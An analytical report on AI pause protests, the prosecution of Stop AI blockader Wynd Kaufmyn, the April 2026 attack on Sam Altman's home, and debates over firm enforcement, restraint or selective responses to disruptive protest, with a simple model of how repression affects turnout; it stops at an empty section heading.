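# Repression, Backfire and the Policing of Disruptive AI Pause Protest

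## AI pause protest and the official response so far

An AI pause is a halt to the development of the most capable AI systems, either for a set period or until governments have rules that make it safe to continue. The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on large-scale technological risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. The laboratories carried on. Groups formed to press the demand, mostly through ordinary politics such as rallies, marches and visits to legislators. A few campaigners have chained a company's doors or gone on hunger strike outside its offices. Police have arrested people who blocked doors and occupied a lobby, and in August 2026 one of the door-blockers, a retired teacher, began a week in jail. In April of that year, someone attacked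 the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The man charged with the attack had spent time in the campaigners' online forums.

### Who wants a pause, and what kind

The campaigners share a fear of losing control of the technology. According to Futurism, Michaël Trazzi, an organizer with the group Stop the AI Race, told reporters in March 2026 that an AI able to automate AI research and improve itself could lead to human extinction. He also said that the heads of the AI laboratories call the risk real. Members of another group, Stop AI, often cite the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who has given a 20% chance that the kinds of AI now in development could "wipe us out", according to the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. The campaigners disagree about the remedy and about which tactics are acceptable.

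*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) describes the common origin of the two best-known groups. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023 and took the name from the open letter. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Its largest funder is now the Future of Life Institute. PauseAI wants to halt "dangerous frontier AI" (frontier models are the most advanced at a given time) and rejects lawbreaking. Holly Elmore directs PauseAI US, a separate organization. In April 2026 she was preparing a demonstration on Capitol Hill and meetings with members of Congress.

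Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter split from PauseAI and started Stop AI in 2024. They wanted to use civil disobedience, meaning open, nonviolent lawbreaking for a political end, usually by people who accept arrest. Elmore says of the split, "I kicked them out." Stop AI demands a permanent international ban on AI development, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. In late 2025, KQED found that the small group consisted mostly of people who had once shared a house. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025, Kirchner after he allegedly assaulted a colleague, but Reichstadter was still speaking at the group's events in June 2026.

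Stop the AI Race directs its demand at named executives. In March 2026, nearly 200 people joined its protest outside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and asked its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to commit publicly to a pause. They then marched to OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI with similar demands. Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in the United States up to then. If he is right, these protests were still small in early 2026.

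Irreplaceable, the newest organization, has the broadest base. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labor unions launched it in August 2026 to "give voice to anxiety and anger about AI" and to push Congress to legislate, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). It asks for a freeze so that the public and Congress can set limits on how companies develop and use AI. This is a much milder request than Stop AI's ban because it assumes that development will resume.

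Some student protesters are on the edge of the pause movement. In August 2026, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI organization QuitGPT ran a month of actions in more than 20 states under the slogan "Dump Big Tech". Raya Gupta, one of their student organizers, spoke of jobs after college, clean drinking water and elections that technology companies buy. People from QuitGPT had joined the March rally for a pause, so the campaign and the pause movement share members more than arguments.

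Local opponents of data centers want to keep them out of their own communities, which is a different goal from pausing AI training. *The Number of Regular People Being Arrested for Protesting Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) describes residents across the United States who risked arrest over local projects. They succeed if the developer abandons the site, even if the company then builds in the next county and trains the same model there. A pause on training would not remove any buildings. The two groups borrow each other's language, and protesters at a pause rally in October 2026 carried signs reading "Water For People, Not Data Centers". But we can learn little from arrests at a county planning meeting about how Stop AI's members will respond to a jail sentence, because they and the local opponents believe different things about what is at stake.

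The demands also differ in who could grant them. Amodei could promise a pause at Anthropic, but competitors could ignore it. Only governments could enact an international ban, so protesters cannot obtain one from the company they blockade or the police who remove them. Some Stop AI members have reached the same conclusion and begun protesting at San Francisco's City Hall.

### From walkouts to occupations

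On October 20, 2026, activists in 50 American cities and college campuses walked out to call for a freeze. Irreplaceable organized the rallies, and an organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke at the one in San Francisco, where about two dozen people held signs outside an OpenAI office. Most people who take part in AI pause protests do so at lawful events like these.

A hunger strike is also usually lawful, and it blocks nobody's way. The striker bears the harm, while publicity and the prospect of someone collapsing at its door put pressure on the company. In September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He wanted Amodei to meet him, acknowledge that AI could end humanity and call for a stop to its development. Trazzi and Denys Sheremet fasted at the same time outside Google DeepMind's London offices. Trazzi fainted and ended his fast on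 the advice of two doctors, The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported, while Sheremet planned to continue. The London strike had ended by the time Reichstadter stopped. He had gone 30 days without food or an answer from Amodei, and he said that his "body was beginning to shut down", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

A second hunger strike outside Anthropic began on November 23, 2026. Elliot Callender, who is 22, wants the company to give up recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) connected the protest with Anthropic's disclosure that month, in the filing for its stock market listing, that its technology had passed a threshold that called for precautions against recursive self-improvement. Callender's other demands include a halt to all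 AI training at Anthropic, a notice on every product titled "AI might kill everyone", and the spending of at least 80% of the company's cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. Any one of Callender's eight conditions would end the fast, according to TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026). Callender would stop if their health declined past limits set beforehand. A second person joined on the second day, and on Thanksgiving several more sat down with Callender at a table of empty plates. Anthropic did not immediately reply when Davis asked for comment. The strike reached its tenth day on December 2, according to *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), an article about how far the AI safety movement is ready to go.

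Police get involved when protest becomes disruptive, meaning that it nonviolently stops other people from going about their business. The best-documented case is Stop AI's blockade of OpenAI on February 22, 2025, which led to the trial described below. The closest equivalent in Washington took place on August 10, 2026, when more than 30 students occupied the lobby of the building that houses OpenAI's lobbying office there. Sunrise and QuitGPT organized the action. Wilkins (2026), in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*, reported that the students unfurled a banner reading "Stop Stealing Our Future" and held the lobby for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry. The arrests are only accusations, and the article gives no outcome for any of the 13.

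The most recent blockade took place on November 19, 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026) reports that more than 100 people demonstrated at the company's headquarters and that police arrested at least four of them, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors. Officers then formed a line across the entrance. The remaining demonstrators continued to hold signs and walk around the building, so the police distinguished between blocking the door and protesting beside it, as San Francisco officers had done at OpenAI 21 months before.

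### The Kaufmyn trial

The February 2025 blockade took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed. Kirchner announced through a bullhorn that the group was going to lock the company's doors. Reichstadter fastened a steel chain through the handles of the front door and sat down in front of it with Wynd Kaufmyn and others. Kaufmyn had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. Some members of the group already faced charges from protests at OpenAI in 2024.

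The San Francisco District Attorney's press release, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, gives the prosecution's account of what followed. OpenAI called 911 and asked police to remove the protesters. Officers told them that they were on private property and could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the officers cited them and cut the chain from the door.

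Prosecutors brought four misdemeanor charges against Kaufmyn:

- interfering with a business;
- trespassing with intent to interfere with a business;
- unlawful assembly;
- refusing to disperse at the scene of a riot.

The last two sound more serious than the events were. Under California law, two people who gather to do something illegal can count as an unlawful assembly, and the wording about riots comes from a statute that also covers orders to leave such gatherings.

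Kaufmyn and her co-defendants, Reichstadter and Kirchner, told KQED that they had prevented OpenAI from operating and were going to court to draw attention to their cause. Stop AI advertised the trial as the first in which ordinary jurors would consider whether AI threatened humanity with extinction. In November 2025, while Altman was on a theater stage, someone from the defense team served him with a subpoena to testify. His lawyers fought it, and a judge quashed it in December. By then Kirchner had missed a hearing, and the court had issued a warrant for his arrest. Police also jailed Reichstadter in December for allegedly returning to OpenAI in breach of a court order.

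Kaufmyn therefore went to trial first, in June 2026, some 16 months after the blockade. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity, a defense that excuses a crime if the accused committed it to prevent a more serious harm. This defense is difficult in most protest trials because the harm has to be imminent and the crime has to be capable of averting it. It is hard to show that locking the door of a closed office on a Saturday could avert such a harm. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who has long warned about advanced AI, testified as an expert for the defense. The jury found Kaufmyn guilty on all four counts. Brooke Jenkins, the district attorney, said the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may "endanger public safety as a means to an end". Kaufmyn said the result had made her "disappointed in humans".

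Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the count of interfering with a business, which Mishaan said was "because of first amendment issues". That left three convictions. Kaufmyn could have received up to a year in jail and had guessed she would get about 30 days. She received 14 days, of which she had to serve seven because each day in jail counts as two. The court also imposed fines and fees, which she could work off through 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan said she would challenge the stay-away order.

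Kaufmyn, by then 69, began her seven-day jail sentence on August 14, 2026. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) described her as believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. That could be true only of jail sentences, since Reichstadter had been in jail eight months earlier while awaiting his own trial.

To the prosecutors, the offer of the sidewalk shows that the state left the protest alone and punished only the obstruction. Stop AI's members had no use for the offer because they had come to obstruct, and they had said beforehand that they were willing to take the consequences. The prosecution also gave them publicity they wanted. Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet at the press conference Kaufmyn held at the start of her trial, but her week in jail reached readers in Britain and the national audience of Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's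 an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. Publicity doesn't necessarily bring recruits, though, and about 20 supporters came to both the press conference and the sentencing.

The sentence did not persuade Kaufmyn to stop either. She said she would go on organizing from jail. Before the judge told her to keep away from OpenAI, she and her colleagues had already begun to shift their attention from the companies to the city's elected supervisors. Any later drop in blockades at OpenAI may therefore be partly due to that shift rather than to the court.

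### The attacks of April 2026

On April 10, 2026, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, on suspicion of trying to firebomb Altman's home. Authorities allege he then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. The district attorney's office charged him with attempted murder, attempted arson and possession of a destructive device, among other counts, and federal prosecutors also charged him, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). District Attorney Jenkins called the attack an attempt on Altman's life.

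His public defender, Diamond Ward, answered that the case was "a property crime at best" and that her client had been in an acute mental health crisis, according to Bloomberg's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). A judge found him a danger to the public and kept him in custody. On May 5 he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson, the Associated Press (2026) reported. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported that on July 8 a judge set the date of the preliminary hearing and further details of his mental health came out. At that hearing, a California court decides whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. The charges were still unproven in July, and his state of mind is likely to be the main dispute if the case reaches a jury.

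Two days after the first incident, police arrested two more people over a gunshot near Altman's property. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that it was unclear whether the shot was related to him. It is safer to leave the incident out of any count of attacks on AI executives until a court establishes a motive.

The first case bears more directly on the pause movement. The suspect had a manifesto that warned of human extinction from AI. About two years earlier, he had joined PauseAI's public Discord chat server, where he posted 34 messages. In one, from December 2025, he wrote, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI says none of the messages explicitly called for violence. He also introduced himself on Stop AI's forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. The group says he was told firmly that it would and posted nothing more. Both organizations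 condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

Observers drew opposite lessons. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and longtime critic of both groups, told Goldman that people who keep announcing imminent extinction should not be surprised when a follower takes extreme action, even if nobody has called for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, warned against conflating groups that want regulation or a pause with groups that want to destroy technology by force. He thinks that ignoring people's concerns feeds resentment, and cited the Luddites, the English textile workers who turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about new machinery. Both explanations fit a single case about equally well, but they lead to very different advice, because the first treats the groups' warnings as part of the danger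 and the second treats the groups as an outlet worth keeping open. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, made a version of the second argument when she said that nonviolent organizing gives people "something other than violence to do".

### Five terms

Research on protest has its own terms for how authorities push back, and some of them have a narrower or broader meaning than in everyday speech.

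*Repression* is any action by a state or a private body that makes protest harder or riskier, such as jailing Kaufmyn for a week. The term applies whether or not the action was right. Arresting a person who has padlocked an office door is repression in this sense, even if the police should make the arrest.

*Deterrence* is the reduction of an act by raising its expected penalty, which is the severity of the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. A student who would have joined the next occupation in Washington might read about the 13 arrests, think of future employers and stand outside with a sign instead. The arrests would have deterred her from occupying a lobby but not from protesting, and a study that measured only one of these would miss part of the effect. Deterrence also depends on what protesters weigh the penalty against. Kaufmyn told KQED that she saw a credible risk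 of human extinction within one to three years, and a week in jail is minor by comparison.

*Demobilization* is a fall in participation or the end of a campaign. If a group brings 20 people to City Hall in June and five in December, it has demobilized, whether the other 15 stayed away because they were frightened, bored or satisfied. Repression is one of several possible causes.

*Backfire* is the case in which repression leaves a movement with more support or participation than it would otherwise have had. For example, police arrest four people at a door, and 50 newcomers come the following week because they saw the arrests on the news. Backfire is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without the arrests. Stop AI's own numbers illustrate the problem. About 20 people stood with Kaufmyn at the start of her trial, and five months later more than 100, including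 Stop AI members, demonstrated outside Anthropic. Her jail term came between the two events, but so did Irreplaceable's launch, a national walkout and Anthropic's disclosure about self-improving AI, and the second protest fell on the day of a widely reported stock market listing. Any of these could have raised turnout.

*Radicalization* is a shift by a group or a person towards accepting or using violence. A campaigner who once sat in front of doors and now argues that the staff inside deserve to be hurt has radicalized. A campaigner who used to hold a placard and now chains the door has escalated, but only from one nonviolent tactic to another. People arguing about AI protest often treat escalation as a step towards radicalization. Whether it is, and whether arrest speeds up the process, are empirical questions.

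## Three views of how to respond to disruptive protest

People who disagree about how to treat Stop AI's blockades agree that governments should act against violence such as firebombing. In the US Department of Justice's press release on the Altman case, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges*, officials promised "the full force of law enforcement" and said they would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the accused man had meant to change public policy. Jenkins, whose office also prosecuted Kaufmyn, promised to pursue the case "to the fullest extent of the law", according to Fox News. Lubrano wants governments to listen to critics of AI but also to dismantle violent networks.

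The dispute is about how to respond to protesters who break the law without hurting anyone, and to the far larger number who break no law. Most of the arguments favor firm enforcement, restraint or selective response. Few of the people who make them belong to an organized camp, and some were writing about other causes.

### Firm enforcement

The simplest argument for prosecuting blockaders is that a law against blocking doors applies to everyone who blocks one. If prosecutors excused Stop AI because human extinction would be terrible, they would have to judge the seriousness of every other cause too, and the outcome of a trespass case would depend on the prosecutor's politics. Tal Fortgang, a legal policy fellow at the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, has done more than anyone else quoted here to develop the case for heavier penalties. In *Stop Tolerating Civil Terrorists Masquerading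 As First Amendment Warriors*, he argues that a protester's message has no bearing on whether the act is a crime. He accepts wide protection for speech. In a newspaper article quoted in the Capital Research Center's *A Conversation with the Manhattan Institute’s Tal Fortgang*, he wrote that the First Amendment protects people who chant "death to America", "and it should", but does not protect them when they block roads or occupy a campus. He also argues that a blockade can be a crime even if it is nonviolent, since many laws forbid nonviolent acts.

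Employees and owners also have a right to reach their desks and open their doors, and they get no say in whether a protest is worth the disruption. Shapiro and Fortgang (2025) made this argument in a court brief about a traffic blockade that had made one man miss his flight and an important work dinner. The Washington Examiner's *When ‘protests’ turn physical, snuff them out* (2023) argued more bluntly that no right to protest includes "the right to deny rights to others". After the Kaufmyn verdict, Jenkins made a milder version of the argument in the San Francisco District Attorney's statement, calling public safety "critical to ensuring all of the other rights that we cherish". The argument is weaker for the February 2025 blockade, when the offices were closed, than for the November 2026 blockade of Anthropic, which took place on a Thursday.

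Fortgang's main worry is what happens when nobody prosecutes. The Manhattan Institute's *Model Legislation*, a template for state legislatures, argues that legislators wrote laws on disorderly conduct and similar misdemeanors with individual offenders in mind, so the penalties are small and prosecutors seldom think a case worth their time. An organized group can exploit this by repeatedly committing the same small offense together. Each unpunished action "emboldens them to escalate", so the template argues that the state should impose heavier consequences on the people who take part in, fund or organize such actions. Fortgang calls the tactic "civil terrorism", meaning the use of minor crimes to make life so unpleasant for the public that it gives in to a political demand.

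Much of Fortgang's evidence comes from pro-Palestinian protest. In City Journal, the institute's magazine, he criticized the San Francisco district attorney's handling of dozens of people who had blocked a bridge in November 2023. By his account, they only had to avoid breaking the law for two months to escape further consequences, and they called the deal "a collective victory". City Journal's *Prosecute the New York Bridge Blockers* made the same prediction about New York, where a few hundred people had closed three bridges and a tunnel after months of smaller protests. Fortgang also points to the Weather Underground, the American group that moved from smashing windows to bombing government buildings in the 1970s. He thinks harsher penalties for its early offenses might have contained it, but that federal agencies relied on surveillance instead, overstepped the Constitution and missed their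 chance. His argument therefore depends on the claim that unpunished disruption can grow into violence.

Fortgang distinguishes today's blockaders from the civil rights movement, which also broke laws. He argues that Martin Luther King Jr. and his allies violated unjust laws to expose them and sought sympathy through arrest, whereas blockaders break laws they have no objection to and intend to do so again. Stop AI fits this description only in part. Its members do not oppose trespass laws, but they complain that no law stops companies from building dangerous AI, and they cannot break a law that does not exist. Kaufmyn also stood trial and served her sentence, as the civil disobedience tradition expects, though Kirchner missed a hearing.

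Holders of this view would differ over the February 2025 blockade. Jenkins's office used existing misdemeanor law, which treats chaining a door over AI the same as chaining it over a rent dispute. The Washington Examiner's writer wanted "the maximum allowable penalties" for road blockades. Applied to Kaufmyn, that would have meant up to a year in jail rather than 14 days. Fortgang's proposal would make some offenses felonies, but it is less clear how it would have applied to the blockade. His clauses on blocking cover roads, sidewalks and houses of worship, so they would not cover the door of a private office. A broader clause makes any unlawful act a felony if the offender intended "to coerce or intimidate the civilian population". A jury would have had to decide whether people who locked one company's door, and who said they wanted to draw attention to a danger, had that intention. If it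 found that they did, anyone who knowingly organized or funded the blockade would also have committed a felony.

That clause is in tension with the principle that the law applies whatever the cause. It makes trespassing a felony when the aim is to frighten the public into changing a policy, while trespassing to sleep somewhere for free is a misdemeanor. Fortgang can reply that the clause targets coercion, whatever the opinion behind it, and that criminal law often punishes an act more severely when the intention is worse. But prosecutors would have to establish that intention from protesters' political statements, so speeches and leaflets would become evidence.

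The strongest evidence against firm enforcement would be that blockades become more frequent or more dangerous in places that jail blockaders than in similar places that let them off. This would weaken the prediction that jail deters blockades, but not the claims about equal treatment and the rights of employees. Someone who thinks Kaufmyn deserved jail because she broke the law could accept that her sentence brought Stop AI new members and still think the sentence was right.

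### Restraint

Advocates of restraint think the authorities have more to lose by punishing nonviolent protesters than by putting up with them. The moral and practical arguments for this view tend to come from different people.

The moral argument is that nonviolent lawbreaking is an established form of dissent that societies have often been grateful for later. *Law of Protest*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, credits protest movements that opposed the status quo with winning many rights. Two of its examples are the March on Washington, which helped bring about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the Stonewall uprising, which helped start the LGBTQ rights movement. Neither closely resembles a blockade, since the march was a lawful rally and the crowd at Stonewall fought the police. The sit-ins at segregated lunch counters are a better precedent. Protesters there occupied private property,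 refused to leave and accepted arrest, and few people now think they should have gone to jail. Officials can accept this argument without believing that Stop AI is right about extinction, as long as they allow that they may be misjudging a cause, as officials misjudged the sit-ins in the 1960s.

Khan (2026), in *AI Safety Protester Jailed*, applied this reasoning to Kaufmyn on behalf of the human-rights group HRRC. The group condemned her imprisonment and asked authorities not to punish activists "disproportionately" for peaceful protest and free expression. This wording allows for some penalty, but Khan did not say what a proportionate one would be. Supporters of firm enforcement would deny that chaining another person's door is free expression. American courts do not generally recognize a right to protest on private property against the owner's wishes, so the group's claim is stronger as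 an appeal to mercy and history than as a legal argument.

The practical argument begins with the claim that heavy penalties also affect people who never break the law. Greenpeace's *Fossil Fuel Anti-Protest Bills in Montana, Virginia and Illinois Threaten Free Speech* argues that broadly worded laws let officials "hang the threat of prosecution over activists' heads", even if they never bring the worst charges or later drop them. One of its examples is a Montana bill that protected "critical infrastructure" even where there was no fence or sign, so a marcher who took a wrong turn could be charged with entering an unmarked site. A charge can also do harm long before a verdict. Type Investigations' *The War on Protest* (2024) described a man charged by Georgia prosecutors with domestic terrorism over protests against a police training center near Atlanta. He had struggled to find work and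 depended on donations for his rent, and the charge was among the first results when anyone searched his name. The same article reported that twenty-one states had raised penalties for common protest offenses since 2017.

Critics of the "extremist" label make a related argument about surveillance. In December 2025, police analysts in Philadelphia warned that opponents of data centers might turn violent. They listed disruptive protest, calls for boycotts and "extensive criticism of higher utility bills" among signs of rising risk. Paul Hetznecker, a civil rights lawyer in the city, objected that this turned protected speech into "a breeding ground for something more sinister", according to The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI* (2026). He hoped that police attention would not discourage people from discussing what data centers do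 to their neighborhoods. The police department replied that such assessments help agencies understand emerging threats and do not treat lawful speech as a crime. Android Authority quoted Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, who fears that the label "anti-tech extremism" could spread to ordinary people who lawfully oppose the AI industry.

This part of the case has support on both left and right. *Critics of AI Aren't Anti-Tech Extremists*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls the label a shortcut to silencing critics and freeing large technology companies from democratic limits. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, grants that it is "not absurd" to fear vandalism or violence but opposes "broad and vague new categories" of people for the FBI to watch. Reason also blames politicians for extreme anti-technology talk and wants less AI regulation, while Jacobin wants more public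 control of the companies. Opposition to surveillance is therefore weak evidence that a person sympathizes with the protesters. Hetznecker and Reynolds were also defending lawful speech, and neither argued that police should ignore a chained door.

The last practical claim is that jail creates martyrs. Gazetteer SF reported that Kaufmyn went to trial prepared for jail, and Khan notes that supporters have called Kaufmyn the "Rosa Parks of AI Risk". Jail is a poor deterrent to a protester who welcomes it, and it may win her cause new supporters.

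This claim is in some tension with the warning about frightened bystanders, since it predicts that punishment will enlarge a movement, while the warning predicts that punishment will shrink it. Both could be true of different people. A jail sentence might scare a nurse with two children and a professional license away from a lawful rally, while persuading someone already willing to be arrested that the cause is worth more sacrifice. The movement would then lose its most cautious members and keep its boldest, which is the outcome advocates of restraint should fear most.

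At OpenAI in February 2025, restraint would probably have ended the matter soon after the police cut the chain and issued citations. Prosecutors could have dropped the case or offered the kind of bargain that the bridge blockers received. No one would have gone to jail, and there would probably have been no order to stay away from the building. Paul Butler, a former federal prosecutor who teaches law at Georgetown, objects to going much further. The Justice Department has assigned gang and terrorism prosecutors to political groups, and in TPM's *DOJ Taps Gang, Terrorism Prosecutors to Crack Down on Political Groups* he says that conspiracy and racketeering cases make "less sense for political protesters" than for the mafia. Fortgang disagrees, and his model act would add its new felonies to state racketeering laws.

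Evidence that dropped charges reliably lead to larger and riskier blockades would weaken the case for restraint. So would evidence that short jail terms end disruptive campaigns without driving anyone away from lawful protest or winning the prisoners much sympathy.

### Selective response

Lubrano and Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a political scientist at the Royal Military College of Canada, approach the question from terrorism studies and favor less policing of most protest. They want governments to crack down on violence, leave lawful opponents alone and deal with the complaints that violent people exploit.

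Lubrano (2026), in *A Silent Escalation*, proposes that governments build a proper record of anti-technology attacks, make infrastructure harder to disable, protect potential targets, and distinguish violent extremists from other people with complaints about technology. Protecting infrastructure and people requires no contact with protesters. A spare power line to a data center or a guard outside an executive's home reduces the harm from an attack without giving peaceful campaigners a reason to feel persecuted. He recommends engaging with lawful critics because people whom progress harms "deserve a voice in shaping it" and because repressing their concerns might make extremism more likely.

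The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* argues that a list of people who dislike AI is almost useless for finding an attacker, because millions of people dislike AI and very few will ever attack anyone. It advises analysts to look instead for a specific target, reconnaissance, the ability to carry out an attack and movement towards one. On this account, a police force that watches Stop AI's picket line is wasting officers it could use to follow up a threat against a named person.

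In *Beyond Misuse*, Veilleux-Lepage (2026) argues that violence over technology has tended to occur when people see a concentrated harm, believe that the institutions that could correct it will not listen, and can identify someone to blame. AI can make it hard to identify who is responsible. When an algorithm refuses a benefits claim, its designers may have made the relevant choices months earlier without knowing anything about the claimant, and no official decided the case. He calls this the "accountability gap". Angry people may then turn on whoever is visible, such as a chief executive or a local councilor who voted for a data center. He therefore counts human oversight of important decisions, audits that courts can enforce and working routes of appeal as counterterrorism measures, and he wants governments to respond "through governance rather than enforcement". He describes the article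 as theoretical and says that it does not test hypotheses or predict when violence will happen. Tech Policy Press' *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* builds on his framework.

Many people will suspect that this rewards violence. If someone shoots at a councilor's house and the state then restricts data centers, the next gunman may conclude that shooting works. Fortgang, writing about other protesters, says that "appeasement only emboldens them". Veilleux-Lepage addressed this objection at a George Washington University event, where, The National reported, he complained that technology executives too often confuse regulation with a concession to extremists. His example was New York's temporary halt to data center construction while the state studies the effects on water and the environment. He said the halt would help narrow the accountability gap. His answer is persuasive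 when many people have been lawfully asking for the same rule, because legislators can then truthfully say they are responding to voters. It is less persuasive when a stalled rule suddenly passes in the weeks after an attack, whatever the legislators' reasons.

The two scholars and Jenkins also disagree about whose words are inflaming people. After the attack on Altman's home, Jenkins asked the country to reflect on "incendiary rhetoric" about AI, a phrase that many would apply to warnings of extinction. Veilleux-Lepage pointed to the industry, whose executives keep telling the public that AI will change everything and can't be stopped. He thinks this "AI evangelism" leaves some people feeling that violence is their only recourse. Both criticisms could apply to a laboratory chief who predicts mass unemployment or concedes that AI might end humanity.

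Selective response is harder to apply to the February 2025 blockade, because Lubrano contrasts "legal and non-violent actors" with terrorist networks, and the blockaders were nonviolent but broke the law. The logic of the position suggests an ordinary misdemeanor case with a light penalty, no talk of terrorism, and then some reply to what the protesters said. OpenAI might have met them, or the city might have held a hearing on the risks of advanced AI. Satisfying them would have been much harder. A neighbor worried about water can get a study, a limit on use or a different site, but neither the company nor the city could grant the ban Stop AI wanted, and the group's members might take a polite hearing as proof that the channels are closed.

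The case for selective response would be weaker if governments that listened and regulated early saw as much violence as those that did not, or if attacks became more common after concessions. Evidence about individual attackers is less useful because Veilleux-Lepage's theory concerns whether people believe lawful channels are closed, and almost anyone who turns to violence can be said afterwards to have believed this. Comparisons between places or periods would test the theory better, provided researchers measured how open the channels were before they looked at the violence.

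### Where the three views part

Some of this disagreement is about justice, and no study will settle it. The rest consists of predictions, and a view can be right about one and wrong about another. Jail might empty the blockades, for example, and also push one of the people who stopped coming towards violence. The predictions conflict on six questions:

- Does punishment reduce turnout, and whose? Supporters of firm enforcement expect fewer people at the chained door and no fewer on the sidewalk. Advocates of restraint expect to lose people from the sidewalk.
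- Does punishment make violence more or less likely? Fortgang thinks leniency allowed the Weather Underground to grow. Veilleux-Lepage expects repression to convince more people that peaceful methods are hopeless.
- Whom does the public blame? If people dislike blockaders however the police treat them, officials can afford to be patient. If a retired teacher in a cell changes minds, her sentence may cost the authorities more than her blockade did.
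- Does the behavior of the police change what a crowd does next? San Francisco officers offered the sidewalk before they cited anyone. The Washington Examiner's writer wanted police to use tear gas and tasers on road blockers who resisted arrest.
- Does monitoring find attackers in time, or does it mostly frighten lawful critics? The Philadelphia police and Hetznecker disagree about this, and the Counter Extremism Project thinks the answer depends on what analysts look for.
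- Can leaders restrain their own side? Fortgang wants prosecutors to go after organizers because he thinks they drive escalation. If organizers are instead the people who tell newcomers that talk of violence will get them banned, as Stop AI says it told the man charged with attacking Altman's home, then jailing them could remove one of the few restraints on their most desperate followers.

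## Whether repression shrinks or swells protest

Social scientists have argued for half a century about whether repression reduces protest, using evidence from strikes, student revolts and uprisings against dictators. Some have found that it does, some that it increases protest and some that it does neither. All of them could be right, because repression gives people reasons both to stay away and to join.

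### The decision to join

Much of this research starts from a simple account of one person's choice. She joins a protest when

expected benefit + moral satisfaction + anger at injustice > expected penalty + ordinary costs.

The expected benefit is what a person would gain if the protest won, multiplied by the chance that her own presence makes the difference. In a crowd of thousands that chance is close to zero, so someone who cared only about the result would stay at home and leave the protesting to others. She gets moral satisfaction from taking part whether or not the protest succeeds. Anger also makes taking part rewarding, but it depends on what the authorities have done. The ordinary costs include a lost Saturday and the bus fare.

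This example uses invented numbers to show how the same penalty can both lower and raise turnout. Suppose 100 people in a town sympathize with a cause. The table gives the left side of the inequality for each group, in points, before and after a video circulates showing officers dragging away a 70-year-old woman.

| Group | People | Before the video | After the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted | 20 | 50 | 60 |
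| Regulars | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Lukewarm, angered by the video | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Lukewarm, unmoved by it | 20 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose attending a protest is a burden of 10 points, in time and trouble, for everyone. When the police arrest nobody, 20 devoted protesters and 30 regulars come. Then the police start arresting one protester in ten, and each arrest does 150 points of harm to the person arrested. The expected harm from arrest is 15 points, which raises the total burden to 25. The regulars stay at home, and turnout falls from 50 to 20. The following week the police make arrests at the same rate, but everyone has now seen video of the earlier arrests. The regulars come back, 30 lukewarm supporters join them, and turnout rises to 80.

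If the police now arrest three people in ten, the drawbacks of attending rise to a total of 55 points. Unless anger rises too, only the devoted still come, and turnout falls back to 20. Turnout therefore follows a hump-shaped curve, rising under mild repression and falling under harsh repression. This happens when the first arrests cause most of the anger. If arrests caused little anger but beatings caused a lot, turnout would fall and then rise. Both curves are consistent with the arithmetic, so only evidence about how anger grows can show which is right.

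Devoted protesters barely respond to repression. They would keep coming until the expected penalty reached 50 points, more than three times the penalty that first kept all the regulars away. A campaigner who expects human extinction within a few years is likely to be in this group.

Two further effects can make turnout jump. A police force that can process only ten arrests a day threatens half of a crowd of 20 but only one person in a hundred in a crowd of 1,000, so each person's risk of arrest falls as a protest grows. Steinert-Threlkeld, Chan and Joo (2022), in *How State and Protester Violence Affect Protest Dynamics*, also argue that when the police response is milder than bystanders had feared, some of them decide that protesting is worth the risk. A person who stayed away from a blockade for fear of a beating might come to the next one after watching officers hand out citations.

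The account is weak because it can be made to fit any result afterwards, with a rise in turnout attributed to anger and a fall to fear. Researchers can test it only if they measure anger and fear separately from turnout.

### Why the studies disagree

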